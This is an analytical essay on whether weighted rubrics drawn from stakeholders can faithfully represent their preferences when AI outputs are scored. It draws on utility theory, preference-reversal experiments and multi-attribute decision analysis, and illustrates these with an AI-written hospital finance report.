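# Whether rubrics elicited from stakeholders can stand in for their true preferences in AI alignment evaluation

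## Rubrics, utility functions and the claim under test

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a piece of work. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) traces rubrics to education, where assessors began to score several aspects of a piece of work separately because a marker who gives one overall grade tends to let a single strong impression affect the rest of the assessment. AI developers now use rubrics to score outputs that have no single right answer, such as research reports or medical advice. The criteria often come from the AI system's stakeholders, the people or groups whose wishes its output is supposed to satisfy. A high score then looks like evidence that the system is aligned with those people, in the sense that it produces what they would want.

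### A report worth 80 points

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent, a language model that can open files and run code, for a report on the hospital's finances. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes rubrics to guide the work of others, and includes a sample rubric for a healthcare financial report. The rubric divides 100 points among nine criteria, with 25 points for structure, 50 for verification of the content and 25 for quality.

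The agent delivers a valid Word file with the required sections and a chart. Its revenue totals match the hospital's books, and its figures are consistent with one another. The tone is professional, and the manager could act on the recommendations. But the report lists the wrong categories as the three largest sources of revenue and expense, and its formatting is very messy.

| Part | Criterion | Who or what checks it | Points | Earned |
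|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Valid Word file | code | 10 | 10 |
| Structure | Required sections present | code | 10 | 10 |
| Structure | Includes a chart or table | code | 5 | 5 |
| Verification | Revenue totals match the source | code | 20 | 20 |
| Verification | Figures internally consistent | model and code | 15 | 15 |
| Verification | Top three revenue and expense categories correct | model | 15 | 0 |
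| Quality | Professional tone | model | 10 | 10 |
| Quality | Actionable recommendations | model | 10 | 10 |
| Quality | Polished formatting | model | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 100 | 80 |

The verifier is the program, model or person that decides whether an output meets a criterion. Here, code alone checks 45 of the points, a language model alone checks 40, and the remaining 15 need both.

To write the calculation down in general, let x be the task and y the output. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The verifier's decision on criterion j is a number vⱼ between 0 (not met) and 1 (fully met). The rubric score is then

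score(x, y) = w₁v₁(x, y) + w₂v₂(x, y) + … + wₙvₙ(x, y)

For the hospital report, the weights are the points divided by 100. Seven of the nine decisions are 1 and two are 0, so the score is 0.80. Because a decision may also fall between 0 and 1, a more lenient verifier could give two thirds of the credit for getting two of the three categories right. That would add 10 points and raise the score to 0.90.

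Other rubrics calculate the score differently. Some include negative points for things an output should not do. The usual formula, given in *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), adds up the points of every criterion that applies, including penalties, and divides by the total of the positive points. If the hospital's rubric also deducted 20 points for naming a patient, an otherwise identical report that named one would score 60 out of 100. Some rubrics weight every criterion equally, which would give the original report seven ninths, or 0.78. Others give a language model the whole rubric and the output and ask for one overall number, which the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) calls implicit aggregation. With this method, nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

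The alternative to all of these is a holistic judgement, which assesses the output as a whole without a list of criteria. Masters and colleagues took their tasks from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), whose makers prefer this method. Its headline result comes from professionals who ranked unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, taking over an hour per comparison on average. A finished rubric is much quicker to apply, and it leaves a record of where the agent lost points, so the hospital manager can see that it lost 15 over the revenue and expense categories.

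### Order and size

The 80 points can reflect what the manager wants only if they match something, usually taken to be her preference ordering. This is a ranking of all the reports the agent might write, from the one she would most like to receive to the one she would least like, with ties allowed. A utility function turns the ranking into numbers by always giving the preferred report the higher number. Masters and colleagues assume that the stakeholder has such a function, which they write U* and call the true utility. The agent cannot see U*, so it uses the rubric score, which it can measure, as a proxy.

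A utility function can carry two amounts of information. An ordinal utility function tells only the order. If the manager prefers report A to B and B to C, then the numbers 100, 50 and 20 represent her preference, and 100, 70 and 20 represent it equally well. In a cardinal utility function the sizes of the differences count too, and these two sets of numbers then describe different managers. For the first, moving from B up to A is a bigger gain than moving from C up to B. For the second it is the other way round. (Cardinal utility has no natural zero or unit, much as a temperature is the same whether one writes it in Celsius or in Fahrenheit.)

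The distinction between the order of preferences and their strength affects what the agent should do. The order is enough to pick the best of three finished reports, A, B and C. It is not enough to choose between a cautious way of working that always produces B and an ambitious one that produces A half the time and C the other half. If the utilities of A, B and C are 100, 50 and 20, the ambitious way is better because it averages 60 against 50. If they are 100, 70 and 20, the order is the same, but the cautious way is better because it averages 70 against 60.

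*ARCANE* uses both notions. Masters and colleagues define functional alignment ordinally: a system is functionally aligned if the proxy ranks outputs in the same order as U*, at least across the outputs that the system tends to produce. They add that optimising such a proxy leads to the same best policy as optimising the true utility. This holds if the agent can be sure of producing its best report, but it need not hold when the agent's results vary, as the choice between the two ways of working shows. Their measure of misalignment, the utility gap, is cardinal, because it is the average squared difference between the true utility and the proxy.

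The two standards can favor different proxies. Suppose the true utilities of two reports are 0.8 and 0.4. A proxy that halves both, to 0.4 and 0.2, keeps the order and has a utility gap of 0.10. A proxy that gives 0.59 to the better report and 0.61 to the worse one reverses the order but has a gap of only 0.044. So the claim that a rubric is close to what the stakeholder wants is ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of closeness. In practice, evaluators tend to use scores cardinally, whether or not they intend to. For example, anyone who averages rubric scores across tasks treats ten points on one task as worth ten points on any other.

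### Where rubrics come from and what people do with them

Any procedure that draws criteria and weights from stakeholders is a form of elicitation. Many rubrics involve no elicitation, or only an indirect kind, because experts write them on behalf of the people who will use the output. For *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a set of financial workflows, one specialist drafted each 100-point rubric and a second tried it on all six tasks that share it. The two then resolved any gaps or conflicts. Producing the cases, reference answers, rubrics and cross-checks for 20 groups of tasks took about 1,200 person-hours.

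Crowds can write rubrics too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed them contested questions put to a chatbot, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each question, participants ranked four answers, rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. After the researchers cleaned the data, 986 questions and around 15,000 criteria remained.

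In *ARCANE*, the stakeholder answers a few clarifying questions from a model before any work begins, and the model turns the answers into a rubric. Our hospital manager might learn only at this point that she has to say whether she cares more about the recommendations or the layout. Models can also write rubrics without a stakeholder, from the task description alone or with expert guidance, as in the method for financial research that *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes. It is common to combine human and model contributions. For *ClinAlign* (2026), clinicians selected, edited and extended criteria that a model had drafted, producing 7,034 examples.

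A rubric can be used to measure a system or to change it. Several current benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use rubrics for measurement. HealthBench Professional, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it, contains 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply to a clinician. Physicians developed a separate rubric for each case, and the score runs from 0 to 100, with an adjustment for length because longer replies can sway automated graders. *LifeSearch* (2026) tests research agents on everyday and professional questions. It has 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, just under 20 per task, which annotators weighted by importance to the user's request. The paper calls each criterion a "rubric", a usage common enough to cause confusion. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) instead applies one rubric to every spreadsheet model that an agent builds. Finance experts wrote its 129 criteria, which the agents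 never see. Of these, 93 always apply and 36 apply only where the task calls for the feature in question.

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained to make outputs that earn high rewards more likely. A rubric score can serve as that reward, which makes it the target of training. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, cites Gunjal and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models on weighted criteria and reported a substantial improvement on HealthBench over rewards based on simple rating scales. HealthBench is also a rubric benchmark, so the experiment used rubrics both to reward the models and to measure their improvement.

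Selection falls between the two and leaves the model unchanged. Masters and colleagues give the agent the rubric as part of its instructions, let it produce several candidate outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Here, *optimisation* covers both training and selection, because in both the score helps to determine which report reaches the manager, whereas in pure measurement the report is already fixed when it is scored.

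### From a high score to an aligned system

People who build rubrics sometimes explicitly infer alignment from a rubric score. Hitzig and colleagues write that their score "transparently measures alignment with our participants' preferences". They caution that a higher score is not always better, because the criteria carry the biases of the crowd that wrote them and may conflict with principles such as safety, and that the data do not represent what all people want from AI. Even with these caveats, their wording implies that there is little gap between the criteria people write down and the preferences they have.

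Spelled out for the hospital, the argument has six premises.

1. The manager has a preference. There is an ordering of possible reports that belongs to her, and a score can match it or fail to match it.
2. A weighted list of criteria can express that preference. Some choice of criteria and weights would give the higher total to whichever of two reports she prefers.
3. Elicitation captures it. The questions put to her, or the experts who write on her behalf, arrive at such a list and not at some other plausible one.
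4. Stakeholders who disagree can share one score. The board, the finance office and the heads of the wards may rank the same reports differently, and a single number can still stand for all of them.
5. The verifier reads the criteria correctly. When it awards 10 points for actionable recommendations, the recommendations are ones that the hospital could act on.
6. Agreement found in tests persists in use. If the score and the stakeholders' judgements agree on a sample of reports, they will go on agreeing on next year's accounts, and also after developers have trained the agent to raise its score.

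From these it follows that an agent with a higher rubric score is closer to what its stakeholders want.

Which premises are needed, and how strong they must be, depends on the claim. If the manager is the only person whose wishes count, the fourth is unnecessary. A developer who measures an agent but never trains it on the rubric needs the sixth to hold for new tasks, but not under optimisation. As worded, the second requires only that the rubric rank reports in the right order, which is enough to say that a report with 80 points is better than one with 70. Saying that the first report gives the manager 80 per cent of what she wanted, or ranking agents by their average score, requires a stronger version in which the sizes of the scores are right as well.

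Nobody can observe U*, so no experiment can skip the premises and compare scores with true preferences directly. Each has to use something observable in place of U*. Hitzig and colleagues used people's rankings of chatbot answers, and Masters and colleagues used another rubric, written by experts.

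## Whether stakeholders have preferences that a rubric could match

The first of the six premises is that the hospital manager has a preference. This is easy to grant, because she plainly likes some reports better than others. But a score has to match a definite ordering of the reports, and people can mean at least four different things when they call an ordering her true preference.

### Four meanings of "true preferences"

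Suppose the agent has written two reports on the same accounts. The full report is 40 pages long and includes a section on a shortfall that the manager caused by overspending on temporary staff. The brief report is four pages long, has a good chart, and leaves out the shortfall.

When a model asks the manager what she wants, she says she wants something thorough. On a busy Monday she finds both reports in her inbox, skims them and forwards the brief one to the board. With a free afternoon and a clear understanding of what the brief report leaves out, she would have sent the full one, because she cares about the hospital. But she may lose her job if the board sees the full report, so it would be better for her personally if they never saw it.

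| Meaning of "true preference" | How to find out | Report that comes first |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | Ask her | Full |
| What she chooses | Watch her | Brief |
| What she would choose on reflection, with full information | Reconstruct it | Full |
| What is good for her | Apply a theory of well-being | Brief |

Her request matches her reflective choice here only by luck. If the extra 36 pages had been padding, she would still have asked for something thorough, but on reflection she would have sent the brief report.

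The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as the ranking a person reaches after considering everything she thinks is relevant to the comparison. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses his view at length. Hausman denies that satisfying even well-informed, rational preferences is the same as well-being, partly because people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests, as the manager would if she sent the full report. He thinks preferences are at best evidence of what is good for someone.

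Rubric builders seldom say which meaning of "preference" they intend. Masters and colleagues start from what the manager says in answer to questions. The participants in *CoVal* ranked finished answers, which is closer to choosing, although their rankings had no consequences for them. Masters and colleagues describe U* as measuring the stakeholder's satisfaction with an output, which could fit any of the four meanings. A rubric that gives 20 points for disclosing shortfalls would match what the manager says she wants but not what she does on Monday.

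### What a utility function requires

Whichever meaning one picks, numbers can represent the manager's ordering only if it is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two reports, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that U* presupposes both properties.

When the number of possible reports is finite, as it is for Word files below a given size, these two properties are enough. We can score each report by counting the reports, itself included, that the manager likes no better than it. If she prefers A to B, then by transitivity every report counted for B is also counted for A. A itself is counted for A but not for B, so A gets the higher score. Infinite sets of options need further conditions, chiefly continuity, which means roughly that a tiny change in an option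 never makes its rank jump. The economist Gérard Debreu published the classic result for such sets in 1954, and Masters and colleagues cite him for their ordinal standard of alignment.

A small example shows what goes wrong without transitivity. Three reports differ in the quality of their figures, recommendations and layout.

| Report | Figures | Recommendations | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | worst | best | middle |
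| B | best | middle | worst |
| C | middle | worst | best |

The manager compares them two at a time and prefers whichever is better in more respects. A beats B on recommendations and layout, B beats C on figures and recommendations, and C beats A on figures and layout. A utility function u would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). The first two inequalities imply u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third, so no utility function can represent her preferences. A rubric will still produce three scores, and they will conflict with at least one of her verdicts. In their review of earlier work, Masters and colleagues themselves cite critics who report that realistic preferences systematically violate transitivity.

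The manager may also compare two more reports, both with correct figures and sound reasoning. Report D recommends closing a rural clinic and balances the budget. Report E keeps the clinic open and leaves a deficit. She cannot say which is better, but she is not indifferent between them. If she were, a small improvement to E, such as a clearer chart, would make her prefer it, but she still cannot rank the two after that change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a preferential gap and cite experimental studies which find that people have such gaps.

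A rubric cannot leave D and E unranked, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. Suppose both reports earn full marks under the hospital's rubric, except that E loses five points out of 100 for messy formatting. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring candidate will deliver D, so formatting decides which recommendation about the clinic reaches the board. Tidying up E would not solve the problem, because the scores would then be equal, which wrongly implies that a small improvement to either report should decide between them.

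### Preferences that people construct

In the example so far, the manager has preferences, with or without gaps, before anyone asks about them. Psychologists have long doubted that people generally have preferences before they are asked. Baruch Fischhoff raised this doubt in the title of a 1991 paper, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

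Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and published it in 1973. Visitors saw pairs of bets such as this one, in chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets gain nine chips on average. The visitors first chose the bet they preferred to play and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent priced the long shot higher. According to Slovic, people setting a price tend to start from the amount they could win, because it is in money like the price, and don't adjust far enough for the odds. They pay more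 attention to the odds when choosing.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect. They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, designed their own study to address them, and still found the reversals. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later tested whether the reversals came from cyclical preferences. Only 10 per cent did. In the other 90 per cent, choosing and pricing gave different orders. This suggests that cycles are the lesser problem for rubrics. A person's choices may be transitive, and so may her prices, but if the two give different orders, there is no single ordering for a score to match.

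Another experiment that Slovic reviews is closer to the task of writing a rubric. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent of them would choose the programme that saved more lives. Setting a rubric's weights resembles filling in the missing figure, because the manager has to say how much good formatting would make up for a given loss of accuracy, while picking one of two finished reports resembles choosing between the programmes. If her answers diverge as these did, a rubric that faithfully reproduces her weights will rank reports differently from the way she chooses between them, and we can't tell from the data which reflects her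 real preference.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI models on people's ratings and comparisons of outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers that people give out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant when they have no view. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information. For example, someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A.

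They then looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would have tended to cancel out, so shifts of this size suggest that the inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. The shifts do not show that the remaining raters were right, because some excluded raters may have held real views that depended on context, and a rater can be consistent because she misreads the question the same way each time.

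*Aligning to Illusions*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of training, explains that collecting more answers may not help because averaging reduces random errors, but framing and context push many people's answers the same way. The paper mainly studies choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for another and go on to defend the one they did not make. In earlier studies it cites, such swaps changed which faces people later preferred and even how they intended to vote. Asking people about their preferences can therefore alter those preferences as well as record them.

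### Is there a rational preference underneath?

One response is to treat the manager's conflicting answers as mistakes and look for the preference she would show without them, which corresponds to what she would choose on reflection with full information. Economists who do this want to respect people's own judgement without being bound by every mistake. Hausman calls the method preference purification.

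Infante and colleagues object that an inconsistency shows only that two answers conflict. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning the mug is a poor reason to double its value, but the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

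They argue that purification implicitly assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, held back by the real person's faulty psychology. To test this, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then suppose that Joe has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but is otherwise unchanged. He now knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing he knows settles how to weigh enjoyment against health, he still has no overall ranking, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. He can act on that feeling without making any error in reasoning. He could make up a ranking for the sake of consistency, but it is hard to see how that ranking would have been his preference all along.

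Real reflection can have the same difficulty. The decision theorist Leonard Savage once preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together these choices violate his own axioms. After reframing the gambles, Savage reversed the second choice and felt that he had corrected an error, although reversing the first would have made him just as consistent.

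Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Customers who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are making one, because everyone agrees that paying less would be better. Much of the hospital's rubric covers mistakes of this kind. If the manager picks a report with false revenue totals because she overlooked them, we can safely say that she would not have wanted it. Her preference for a formal tone, or for giving formatting five points rather than ten, is more like the price of the mug, because there is no agreed standard for calling it a mistake.

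Hausman (2016) questioned the critique's main points, including the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis, and distinguished his position from that of the behavioural economists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), accepted that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, drops the inner agent and appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This answers the complaint about bad psychology but seems less able to answer the one about the mug, since valuing it at either $7.12 or $3.12 in both settings would be coherent.

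Infante and colleagues recommend a more modest option, which is to make conflicting answers consistent for a practical purpose without claiming to have found hidden preferences. They call this regularisation. A doctor who must treat an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent replies to an old survey, may reasonably fit a consistent set of preferences to those replies without having to believe that the patient held them. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic came to a similar view of surveys that ask people to put a price on nature, writing that the designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

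### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that for most purposes the manager's preferences are the wrong target, even if they could be identified. A preference only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons, and without them one cannot tell how the ranking extends to new cases. Two managers may both prefer a brief report, one because the board has little time and the other because it hides the shortfall. They will disagree when the agent offers a brief report that mentions the shortfall.

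Preferences also change. When they change because the manager has learned something, an agent can aim at what she would want if she knew more. The right aim is less clear when her tastes drift, or when she has adapted to bad conditions and no longer expects a report she can understand. An agent that serves her current preferences may even help change them. Some preferences also should not be satisfied. If the manager wants the shortfall kept from the board, a rubric that matched her preferences perfectly would reward the agent for concealing it.

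Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a gap in someone's preferences is a fault to repair. The usual argument that it is a fault is that it can allow a series of trades that leaves her worse off. The manager holds report D and has no preference between D and E, so she may swap D for E. She also has no preference between E and a slightly worse copy of D, so she may swap again and end up with a worse version of what she started with. Drawing on work by Thornley and by Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that she can avoid this loss without filling the gaps in her preferences, by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down.

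They propose replacing preferences with normative standards that suit the system's role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on. For the hospital, these would be the standards of a good financial report, which would include disclosing the shortfall whatever the manager prefers. A rubric might express such standards quite well, and experts who write rubrics on behalf of others may already be doing something similar. But a high score would then mean that the report meets the standards. Whether it also gives the manager what she prefers is a separate question, and so is who sets the standards when the people concerned disagree.

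### What a rubric can still match

Utility theory offers a partial answer to the problem of gaps. Robert Aumann showed in "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (1962) that someone with gaps can still have a weaker kind of utility function, provided that her preferences meet the other usual conditions. Whenever she prefers A to B, A gets the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies that she prefers it. A rubric score of this kind would match every preference she has. She would prefer no other candidate to the highest-scoring one, although she might be unable to compare it with some of them. This guarantee is useful but weaker than the matching order that Masters and colleagues ask for.

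The weaker function still does not show where the gaps are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention alternatives that do, such as utilities expressed as ranges. If D's utility runs from 60 to 90 and E's from 65 to 85, the ranges overlap and the system can hand the decision about the clinic back to the manager. A report with a range from 20 to 40 would rank below both. However, such a method sometimes returns no winner, which is awkward for anyone who wants to train a model or publish a league table.

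The other reply is that stable preferences over a narrow task are enough, without an ordering of everything. Critics concede much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward where people know how to trade one value against another, as in buying groceries or planning a trip, provided that the system's reach is also limited. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. The betting experiments also offer some support, because economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent. A manager who reads a financial report every month and suffers the consequences of bad ones is in a similar position, though it is hard to know whether such experience reveals an existing preference or creates a new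 one.

How far this reply applies depends on the task. Many rubrics cover open-ended or contested questions, such as those in *CoVal*, where stable preferences are least likely. Even a narrow, routine task can require a hard comparison, as the report on the hospital's finances did once it raised the question of the clinic.

So there is little support for the idea that a stakeholder has a complete ordering of outputs that good questions will uncover. But within a given task, the rubric can rank the reports as the manager does wherever she has a preference that stays the same when the question is reworded or repeated a month later. Evaluators can test this by asking her again. Where her answers change or she has no preference, the ranking comes from whoever set the weights, and that person should be ready to defend it.

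A rubric can also be hers in the sense that she helped build it and accepts it after seeing how it ranks real reports. Seeing those rankings may well lead her to change the criteria before she accepts them. The score then measures how well a report meets a standard she has adopted, which need not match anything she wanted beforehand. A rubric that is hers in either sense does not necessarily measure what is good for her. She could lose her job over a report that discloses the shortfall, even if it satisfies every criterion she endorses.

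## Whether a weighted list of criteria can express a preference

Suppose the hospital manager can rank every report the agent might write, with no gaps or cycles. A utility function can then represent her ranking, but it might assign a number only to each report as a whole. A rubric has to add up separate points for correct figures, useful recommendations and layout. The second premise is that such a sum can reproduce her ranking.

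### When adding up points works

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have studied this question since the 1960s. Their central condition is preferential independence. For example, a manager might compare two reports that differ only in tone and recommendations. If the manager's preference never depends on the features the reports share, then tone and recommendations are preferentially independent of the other criteria. Adding up points can represent the manager's preferences only if this holds for every group of criteria, because shared features add the same points to both reports and so cannot affect which total is higher.

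A weighted list of criteria can fail to express a preference even when meeting each criterion always improves a report. Suppose the manager always welcomes detailed tables, a chart and a written explanation. If a report has the explanation, she would rather add the tables than the chart, but if it lacks the explanation, she would rather add the chart, because the board can't follow the tables unaided. The tables would have to be worth more points than the chart in the first case and fewer in the second, so no fixed set of weights can express her preference.

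Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) made preferential independence a standard tool of decision analysis. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory, state the main result for cases where at least three attributes matter. They assume that the attributes are finely graded, so that a gain on one can exactly offset a loss on another, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another. A complete and transitive ranking then has an additive score if and only if it is preferentially independent. That is, there are points p₁, …, pₙ such that the manager likes report x at least as much as report y exactly when

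p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₙ(x) ≥ p₁(y) + p₂(y) + … + pₙ(y)

Here pⱼ(x) is the number of points that x earns on criterion j, which in a rubric is the weight times the verifier's decision.

Most rubric criteria are pass-or-fail or have only a few grades, so the assumption of fine grading does not hold. Independence is still necessary but may not be sufficient. Suppose figures and recommendations can each be good, fair or poor. The manager always prefers better figures and better recommendations, so her preferences are independent. She also makes three choices, adapted from an example by Bouyssou and Pirlot.

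| She prefers | to |
|---|---|
| Good figures, poor recommendations | Poor figures, good recommendations |
| Poor figures, fair recommendations | Fair figures, poor recommendations |
| Fair figures, good recommendations | Good figures, fair recommendations |

Each grade of figures and each grade of recommendations appears once on the left and once on the right, so the two sides must have the same total points, whatever each grade is worth. But a score that matched her choices would give the left side more points in every row, so no additive score can match them. An additive score can reproduce a ranking of finitely many reports only if no set of comparisons in that ranking, of any size, conflicts in this way.

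These results concern only the ranking of reports. If ten points are to mean the same gain everywhere on the scale, further assumptions about strength of preference are needed. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some published applications cite preferential independence to justify an additive score without mentioning these assumptions, and that Keeney and Raiffa's textbook does not discuss them either.

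### Recommendations based on wrong figures

The manager likes a report with recommendations if its figures are right. If the figures are wrong, she would rather have no recommendations, because somebody might act on them. Let F be 1 if the figures are right and 0 if they are wrong, and let R be 1 if the report makes recommendations and 0 if it does not. A plain rubric scores the report as

score = a × F + b × R

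When the figures are right, she prefers the report with recommendations, so a + b > a and b must be positive. When the figures are wrong, she prefers the one without, so 0 > b and b must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, even though her ranking of the four possible reports is complete, transitive and sensible.

Rubric authors can fix this in several ways. The table compares them with a plain sum that gives 20 points for correct figures and 10 for recommendations.

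| Report | Her ranking | Plain sum | Penalty of 20 for wrong figures | Gate on figures | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right figures, recommendations | 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Right figures, no recommendations | 2nd | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong figures, no recommendations | 3rd | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong figures, recommendations | 4th | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

A penalty for wrong figures does not help, because both bad reports lose the same number of points and the one with recommendations still scores ten points higher. A gate sets the whole score to zero when a report fails an essential criterion. This stops the worst report from scoring higher than the other bad one, but it gives both the same score, even though the manager thinks one is worse. That may be acceptable if neither will ever reach the board. It is less acceptable in training, because an agent whose figures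 are always wrong gets no signal that it should at least leave out the recommendations.

An interaction term gives points for a combination of criteria. The last column uses the formula 20F − 10R + 20FR, where FR is 1 only if the figures are right and the report makes recommendations. A conditional criterion expresses the same rule in words: "if the figures are right, add 10 points for recommendations; if they are wrong, deduct 10". Both versions reproduce the manager's ranking.

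Dhole and colleagues propose writing rubrics as computer programs partly so that they can include conditions of this kind. In their example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program rewards alternatives to penicillin and penalises recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning. This condition depends on the patient's question, so a separate rubric for each question could produce the same scores with a plain sum. The manager's problem is harder because the value of recommendations depends on something else in the report.

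Their experiments do not show how much such conditions help. On three benchmarks, the best of nine sets of programs picked the preferred response 53, 91 and 75 per cent of the time, against 52, 76 and 62 per cent for the same criteria in ordinary language. But a language model had to apply the ordinary-language criteria, so the comparison changed the verifier as well as the form of the rubric. The researchers also turned each criterion into a separate function and added up the results with equal weight, so the programs could include conditions within a criterion but not across criteria.

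*ARCANE* uses the word "gate" differently. Its gold rubrics, which experts wrote as the reference standard, begin with a stage called Gate that checks whether the file and its required parts are present. In Masters and colleagues' formula, this stage only adds points to the sum, usually 20 to 30 per cent of the total, but 5 per cent in a rubric for allocating tables to vendors. A healthcare report without the required sections loses 10 points and can still score 90, more than the 80 points of the report described earlier. The weights must also lie between 0 and 1, so the formula cannot subtract points as a penalty. The rubric's author can still put the condition inside a criterion, for example by awarding points only for "recommendations that follow from correct figures".

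Many decision analysts would recommend rewriting the criteria in this way. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the issue with diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and report that many writers blame almost all such failures on a poor choice of attributes. Scoring the menu on how well the wine suits the food would remove the problem. But some rewrite of the criteria will always work. Nine pass-or-fail criteria give 512 possible patterns of results, and a rubric with a separate criterion for each pattern could reproduce any ranking of them, though its author would have to know the whole ranking before writing it. The second premise is therefore informative only if a short list of fairly simple criteria can express the preference.

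Interactions also make elicitation more work. Nine criteria form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and the manager might have a view on any of them. In practice a rubric's author will include the few interactions that seem important, such as the one between figures and recommendations, and assume that the rest do not matter.

Some evidence suggests that people's judgements depart from a plain sum even for simple options. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) asked participants how likely they were to accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risk and effectiveness, shown alone, in pairs and all together. The answers fitted neither an additive model nor an average with constant weights. A better fit was a model in which an attribute's weight depends on how it compares with the others, with a special role for the worst one. The participants gave numerical ratings, so an additive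 model could have mispredicted the ratings and still ranked the vaccines correctly. Even so, the result is a reason to check whether a serious defect counts for more in the manager's judgement than a fixed number of points.

### What a weight means

Even when a weighted sum can reproduce the manager's ranking, she needs to know what the weights mean to choose them correctly. A weight in an additive score is an exchange rate between criteria, or how much of one would make up for a loss on another, and it depends on the range from the worst result to the best. Masters and colleagues describe a criterion's weight as its "relative importance", but Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "common but critical mistake" to ask her questions like how important the figures are compared with the formatting.

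Suppose a report loses three points of value to the manager for every percentage point of error in its revenue total, and five points if its formatting is messy. In one batch of reports, the errors range from zero to 10 per cent. The difference between the least and most accurate totals is then worth 30 points, so the weights for accuracy and formatting should be 30 and 5. She would still prefer a polished report with an error of 1 per cent, which loses three points, to a messy one with no error, which loses five.

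If the agent improves until no error exceeds 1 per cent, going from the worst figures to the best is worth only three points, so the weights should be 3 and 5. If the evaluator keeps the old weights and still gives the least accurate report zero for accuracy, a report with a 1 per cent error will lose 30 points and the messy report will win. The rubric then reverses the manager's preference, even though she cares about accuracy as much as before.

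The same problem affects pass-or-fail criteria. Twenty points for "revenue totals match the source" can be too many if a typical failure is a rounding error, or too few if it is a missing ward. Changing the pass threshold also changes what the 20 points mean.

People do not seem to make the necessary adjustments by themselves. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which participants adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when the range changed. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression from participants' judgements than when participants stated them as ratios. This is a reason to ask the manager to compare whole reports, or to say how large an error she would accept for better formatting, rather than to distribute 100 points by importance.

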